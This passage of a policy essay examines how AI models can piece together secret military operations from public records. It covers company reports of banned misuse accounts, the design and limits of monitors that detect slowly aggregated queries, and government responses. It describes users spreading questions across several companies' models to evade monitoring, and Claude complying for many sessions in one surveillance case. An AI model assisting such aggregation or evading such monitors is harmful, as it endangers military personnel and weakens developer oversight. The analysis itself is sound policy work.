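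In another case in the report, a user in China who claimed to edit an internal defense publication spent dozens of sessions researching American directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or lasers. To identify one microwave device and its supplier, the user had Claude assign probabilities to the candidates and revise them, much as a reader would with the traces of the Vessa operation. The user also drafted public disclosure requests to a foreign military program office, the kind of request that agencies invoking mosaic theory fear. Anthropic banned this account too.

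Other companies have reported less advanced research:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June of that year, describes accounts linked to Chinese hacking groups. Some asked for public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and the locations of particular ground stations. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical clues about them with other companies.
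- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked where US federal offices were and how many federal staff worked in each state. The model answered from public sources, and OpenAI later banned the accounts. These were civilian rather than military targets.
- Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in its February edition, describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to research defense companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. The group usually poses as recruiters. Google disabled its accounts.

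In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported similar research by a Russian military intelligence group, which had asked models about satellite communications and radar imaging.

In the June 2025 case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the users anything they couldn't have got from public sources. That is only partly reassuring, because public sources are all the Vessa gang needs. A model mainly saves the gang time, and OpenAI did not measure how much time its models saved the users.

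These reports can't show how common such research is, since they cover only users whom the companies caught and chose to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The reports do show that monitoring often caught misuse late. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

Bans also have limits. Anthropic banned one operator over biological research, but the operator was back within days. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a system for monitoring the country's phones, and the system kept working after the ban because it was already running on local models.

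### One company sees only part of the work

Users can also spread their requests across several companies' models, so each company may see only a few of them. An OpenAI investigator told Axios that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of what a group is doing (*Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025).

AI companies have helped each other deal with covert propaganda by sharing information. After Anthropic published details of one such operation, OpenAI recognized an actor it had banned the year before, according to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In another case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a propaganda account in Kenya. But the companies were sharing clues about people they already suspected. To detect the three questions that the Vessa gang split among three companies, they would have to compare questions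 from people nobody suspects, which would be much more intrusive.

### Journalists and researchers look like spies

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) notes that hostile users most often do what ordinary users do, research and troubleshooting, which makes them hard to distinguish. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses, whose price requests and supplier searches each looked mundane. A reporter who wants to know who bombed a clinic will ask about missiles, units and satellite images, and a watchdog group may upload 400 contract notices. A detector will probably rate both as more suspicious than a careful spy who asks three short questions.

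A user's stated profession doesn't establish whether their requests are harmful. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation that ran a supposedly independent news outlet as a cover for collecting intelligence. Honest people may also work for a hostile service without knowing it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research center whose Latin American employees apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that Russians ran it. Because these employees had no bad intent, no monitor could have found it in their questions.

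The score should therefore depend more on what a person is collecting than on who the person claims to be. As with single answers, questions about live positions and future dates should raise the score far more than questions about last month's strike, however many of those there are. This would keep most reporters and watchdogs out of the review queue, but not a reporter covering a war as it happens.

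How the developer responds to flags matters as much as how many there are. If it banned everyone the first monitor flagged, it would cut off 10,000 innocent people to stop 90 harmful ones, and if it sent their names to a government, it might endanger some of the reporters among them. A flag should lead only to a closer look. During that review, the model can keep answering under its usual rules. Bans and reports to the authorities should wait for a human decision, and users need a way to appeal.

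### Stored histories are a mosaic too

A monitor can't detect slow aggregation unless the developer keeps records of past requests, and those records are sensitive. A newspaper's questions over a month reveal what it is investigating, and perhaps who its sources are. A monitor that groups related questions makes the records more sensitive, because anyone who steals them or obtains them through a court gets the questions already grouped.

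The navy also has reason to worry. Its supply clerk may ask a chatbot how to store blood at sea, its port officer may ask about tugs, and a lieutenant may ask about tides at Vessa's north beach. The developer's system might group all three questions, although no one in the navy's supply office has seen them together.

Keeping short summaries instead of full conversations reduces the harm, but a summary may leave out a detail that later matters. If developers delete records after 30 days, a monitor could still catch someone following an operation that takes three weeks to prepare, but it would probably miss someone who spends a year studying a weapon. Developers also promise some business customers that they will store nothing, which protects trade secrets but leaves investigators with little to examine afterward.

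### The monitor that must know the secret

A monitor may miss a harmful pattern even with a complete history. The Iranian account was comparatively easy to judge because its requests were for targeting recommendations against a named navy. The Vessa gang's questions don't mention an attack. The monitor would need information about the landing to tell that questions about tugs, blood and an airspace closure matter together this week, and that one about ferry prices doesn't.

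If the navy told the developer, it would have to trust the engineers who maintain the monitor and the reviewers who read its alerts, and anyone who broke into the company's computers could find out too. The developer might also be in another country. Any extra caution about Vessa could itself tip off the gang.

The developer could instead ask a model what each user's collected answers reveal. The developer doesn't need to know the secrets in advance, but the model has to discover them itself. If it works, it will write "the navy will probably land on Vessa on 12 May" in an alert and send it to a reviewer who has no clearance. It will also produce many wrong conclusions, and the reviewer can't check any of them without asking the navy.

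A monitor that looks for a general pattern avoids most of this, because nobody has to give it the secret. It could flag accounts that are collecting the place, time and purpose of any country's future military movements, without drawing a conclusion from them. It would raise more false alarms than a monitor that had the secret, and it would miss some cases where the secret is pieced together from unusual information.

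### Could governments share a list without revealing it?

Governments might still want to tell developers which subjects need extra care, but a plain list of those subjects would be very valuable to a spy.

One idea is to share coded fingerprints instead of words. Technology companies already do this with known child abuse images, so that each company can recognize a copy without receiving the picture. This works because a copy closely resembles the original, but people can ask about a landing in countless ways. There are also so few islands that anyone who obtained the list of fingerprints could compute one for every island's name and see which matched.

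Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The government could use it to compare its sensitive subjects with the subjects that users ask about. But the result is useful only if somebody learns it. If the developer learns that Vessa matched, it learns the secret. If only the government learns of the match, it finds out what people are asking a private company's chatbot, and it still gives the secret away when it asks the company to act.

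False entries hide the real one only if the government chooses them well. Suppose the navy sends developers a weekly list of 50 islands, chosen at random from 1,000, but always includes an island it is about to attack. Vessa would be on the list in every week with an operation there and in about 5 percent of other weeks. An employee who had put the chance of a landing on Vessa at 2 percent could raise that estimate to 29 percent after seeing it on the list. If the navy listed all 1,000 islands every week, the employee would learn nothing, but then the list wouldn't need to be secret. The government could instead publish a rule that developers treat current military movements everywhere with the same care.

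## Choosing government policy

The US government can regulate prediction markets, ask satellite companies to hold back images and refuse FOIA requests. It also has four other tools against inference from public data: instructing its own staff, imposing sanctions, testing AI models and controlling data at the source. In 2026 it used the first three of these four within about ten weeks, but those measures would have done almost nothing to hide the Vessa operation.

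### Instructions to staff

In a notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is on the internet, depends on equipment outside the agency's control, or lacks accreditation for such material. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires agencies to protect.

This rule should prevent some leaks, such as an officer pasting an attack plan into a public chatbot. It doesn't stop the gang on Vessa from inferring secret operations, because the gang reads records that are already public. The rule also allows some leaks from inside the navy. Suppose one clerk asks a public chatbot to draft an email about the fuel delivery on 11 May, and another asks the same chatbot about tides at the north beach. If neither fact is classified or controlled, both clerks have followed the notice,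 but the chatbot company now has two rows of the secret spreadsheet.

ISOO's notice defines a "one-way open" system as one that takes in outside information but doesn't pass on what the user enters. The navy needs something like this to check what its records reveal before it releases them. But the navy should load the public records in advance, because a system that searches the live web for "Vessa north beach tides" gives those words to a search company.

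The notice, signed by ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, acknowledges that the government often adopts AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it, but does not mention the mosaic effect. Thomas is also executive secretary of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on declassification. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) discusses excessive classification and AI tools for reviewing old records, but not what outsiders can infer from new ones.

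The Information Security Oversight Office still lists an April 2017 notice on classification by compilation, issued two months before Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. The office could cheaply update that guidance by telling agencies to test sensitive releases on several models and explaining how to protect the test questions. This would also give Pentagon officials the method they lack for judging the risk that AI could piece together secrets from public data.

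### Sanctions on MizarVision

On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision, the Earth Eye, Chang Guang and the Iranian defense ministry's export center. Such sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it.

The State Department sanctioned MizarVision under an executive order against helping Iran obtain or use arms. It used the same clause for The Earth Eye, Iran's alleged supplier, although it accused MizarVision only of publishing images of American military activity. On this reading, a company can assist an army by publishing images that anyone can view. The order might then also cover a foreign newspaper that labels the aircraft in a satellite image, and whether the newspaper is sanctioned would depend largely on the department's restraint.

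The best evidence of what sanctions achieve comes from Chang Guang, because the United States had already sanctioned it in December 2023. According to the State Department, the company still collected images of American and allied bases for Iran in 2026. Within a month of the new sanctions, it published pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters and called them "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). Sanctions may have driven away customers, but they didn't stop Chang Guang from photographing American sites or publishing the results.

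MizarVision could be more vulnerable, since it owns no satellites. If its pictures of American forces came from Western companies, as Hu Bo believes, a reseller that keeps supplying it now risks penalties. But Vantor and Planet Labs had already denied selling to it, and it could buy from Chinese operators instead. The sanctions don't prevent anyone from viewing its posts, because the emergency-powers law behind them generally exempts published information, including photographs. *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, a China in Space newsletter article, calls the measures vague and unlikely to have any real effect, an opinion that Chang Guang's record supports.

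In August the State Department announced another round of sanctions, partly against people and companies that had "enabled strikes against U.S. forces". Some of that help may have come before May, so the new round doesn't prove that the earlier one failed to deter anyone.

Sanctions can also help a company attract customers. MizarVision tells potential customers that it tracks American forces, and the US government has now officially said that its images show American military activity. The case for sanctions is much stronger against a company that fills orders from a hostile army than against one that publishes what it finds.

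### Testing models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests new AI models for national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give the center access to models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These conditions suit tests of whether a model can infer secret operations, because the questions would be secret and testers couldn't measure what a model can work out if it refused to answer.

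Two presidential documents followed in June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) concerns the AI that the government uses. None of these documents lists inference from public data as something to test.

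| Program | What the public text says about testing |
|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | "National security-related capabilities and risks", with no list |
| Executive order, June | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| National security memorandum, June | Whether the government's own AI is secure, reliable and controllable |
| Voluntary framework, finished in August | Text not published |

A secret test remains possible. The order makes the cyber benchmarks classified, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework that carries out the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that it was still unpublished. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA plays a key role in the testing and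 wants access to all models, but that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies.

The public evidence suggests other priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as a test of hacking. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its name in 2025, it told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the center's first joint benchmark with Scale, an AI company, covers chemistry. (The headline uses a newer spelling of the center's acronym.)

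There are reasons to leave inference out of the tests. A developer can try to train a model not to explain how to make nerve gas, but the ability to connect a tug roster with a blood order is ordinary reading comprehension, and removing it would ruin the model. The executive order also rules out mandatory licensing, so the government couldn't block a model that did too well. And an adversary could use a foreign open-weight model that was never tested.

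Testing would still be worthwhile because it would show which of the government's own records reveal secret operations. Suppose CAISI had 200 questions about past operations, together with the public records from the weeks before each one. If last year's best model answered 30 correctly and a new one answered 50, officials could look at the 20 additional answers and identify the records that made them possible. Thirty days would be too short to change how a country publishes airspace warnings, but long enough to warn people who were planning an operation. The results would have to reach the people who need them, since a harbor office couldn't use a classified score held at the NSA.

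### Controlling data at the source

American open-data policy has recognized the mosaic effect for years. In 2013 the White House budget office told agencies to consider, before releasing data, whether someone could combine it with other public data "in any medium and from any source". Congress put a similar concern into the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in 2019 and makes publication the default for federal data. Nobody could have carried out the 2013 instruction literally, and an official admitted in 2014 that most agencies checked only their own data. An AI agent can now do a rough version of the full check, so the instruction is more practical than it was in 2013.

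The main danger of stricter rules is that agencies will withhold data needlessly. After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies removed maps and other geographic information from their websites. The research institute RAND examined 629 federal geographic datasets and reported in 2004 that fewer than 6 percent seemed useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 percent were both useful and hard to find elsewhere. The researchers were considering attacks on buildings and infrastructure, not inferences about operations, and they did not use AI to combine the datasets. But checking whether the same fact is available elsewhere is still the right test.

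Data brokers are easier to regulate because hardly anyone outside the industry benefits from the sale of soldiers' personal details. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data about American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. They made some purchases through a website with an Asian address. Brokers also offered location data, which they did not buy.

Congress passed a law in 2024 that forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. The law covers precise locations and information that reveals someone's military status. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 also covers Cuba and Venezuela. It bans the sale of precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices, or on any number of devices at hundreds of listed government sites. Brokers must make buyers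 in other foreign countries promise not to resell the data to these six countries.

Rules that control only who can buy location data make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to buy it openly, but they don't stop a front company from lying about who it is or protect the data from theft. In January 2025 a hacker published a sample of location records from the broker Gravy Analytics, and researchers found that it included phones at military bases. A rule that keeps brokers from gathering such data would protect soldiers better.

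Rules on data brokers are worth having because they can stop someone from tracking a marine to their home. They wouldn't hide the Vessa operation, because its records contain no personal data. The Justice Department's rule also exempts information lawfully available in government records.

### Planning for secrets that don't last

Some critics think rules like these can't keep up and officials should expect secrets to come out sooner. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2015 that the half-life of secrets was falling as computers, sensors and copies of data spread. Swire, who had served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, advised agencies to ask, before starting a program, how it would look on the front page of a newspaper.

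A simple calculation shows why the length of preparation matters. Suppose an adversary has the same chance of inferring a secret plan in each week of preparation, and better AI raises that chance from 5 to 10 percent.

| Weekly chance of discovery | Still secret after 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 0.4% |

If the navy can cut its preparations from three weeks to one, the plan will be safer from the better AI than the three-week plan was from the older one. Either AI will probably uncover a plan that takes a year. In reality, the risk usually rises as an operation approaches and leaves more traces, so cutting the busy final week would help more than cutting a quiet week at the start.

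The navy could also decide late, by preparing landings on two islands and choosing between them a few hours before sailing. The tugs and the blood order would then fit both islands equally well, and nobody could infer the choice before the admiral made it. The airspace warning would still have to name the right island, but the navy could issue it later, provided pilots had time to read it.

Officials would also need a plan in case a gang uses AI to discover an operation. The navy could decide in advance which signs, such as extra guards on the beach, would make it postpone a landing.

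This approach has limits. An informant's identity may have to stay secret for a lifetime, and a weapon's weak point for as long as the weapon is in use. Hurried preparation can also kill people, such as when marines land before the hospital has blood for transfusions. Officials who believe that all secrets come out anyway may stop protecting secrets that could be kept.

If secrets are likely to last less long, that is a good argument for having fewer of them, though not for abandoning secrecy. People with fewer facts to protect can take more care over each one. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board have also pointed out that chronic over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence. The board is still pressing for the release of records about the September 11 attacks of 2001, almost 25 years later.

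### When governments infer things about their own citizens

Governments also use inference, including on their own people. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize large amounts of open-source data, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The NSA wants AI to help its analysts search vast collections of data much faster, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Agencies have also bought location data on Americans from brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think this required a warrant, and that it had allowed searches of the American data five times in two and a half years.

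The legal dispute is about whether an inference counts as collection. Most surveillance rules apply when an agency acquires information. One view is that an analyst who draws a conclusion from data the agency already holds lawfully has collected nothing new, just as a detective doesn't need a warrant to reason from evidence. The opposing view is that an agency that works out someone's religion from a year of phone locations has gained a sensitive fact it would otherwise have had to get by asking or spying. If inferences don't count as collection, the agency can avoid the limits on collecting such facts by buying the data needed to infer them.

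American courts have partly accepted the second view. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled that police needed a warrant to track a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, because the whole pattern revealed far more than any single trip. It borrowed the reasoning from *CIA v. Sims*, the case that had let the government keep MKULTRA's researchers secret. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached a device to the car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. The government had objected that the records were imprecise and that investigators had to infer the suspect's location from them. The Court replied that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

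*Carpenter* concerned records that police had demanded from a phone company, and agencies have argued that it doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has objected to the mosaic approach on more practical grounds, because courts would have to decide how many lawful steps add up to a search. Police need to know this before they take the last step. But the government's position is awkward because it argues in FOIA cases that harmless records become sensitive when combined, and has an interest in arguing the opposite when it buys data about its citizens.

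AI developers have tried to set limits of their own. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on or prevent its use.

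The same memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). How much this ban restricts agencies depends on the disputed question of whether an inference from purchased data counts as collection. If it doesn't, an agency could profile a citizen in great detail without doing anything unauthorized or unlawful.

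A workable rule would apply to the question an analyst asks. An agency could require approval and keep a record whenever someone uses AI to learn a sensitive fact about a particular citizen, whether the answer is in a file or the model has to infer it. Analysts could still ask broad questions about foreign armies without approval, and courts wouldn't have to decide how many data points make a mosaic. The rule would miss sensitive facts that a model includes in its answer to a question that didn't need approval, so the agency would also need to delete those facts unless it could have got approval to ask for them.
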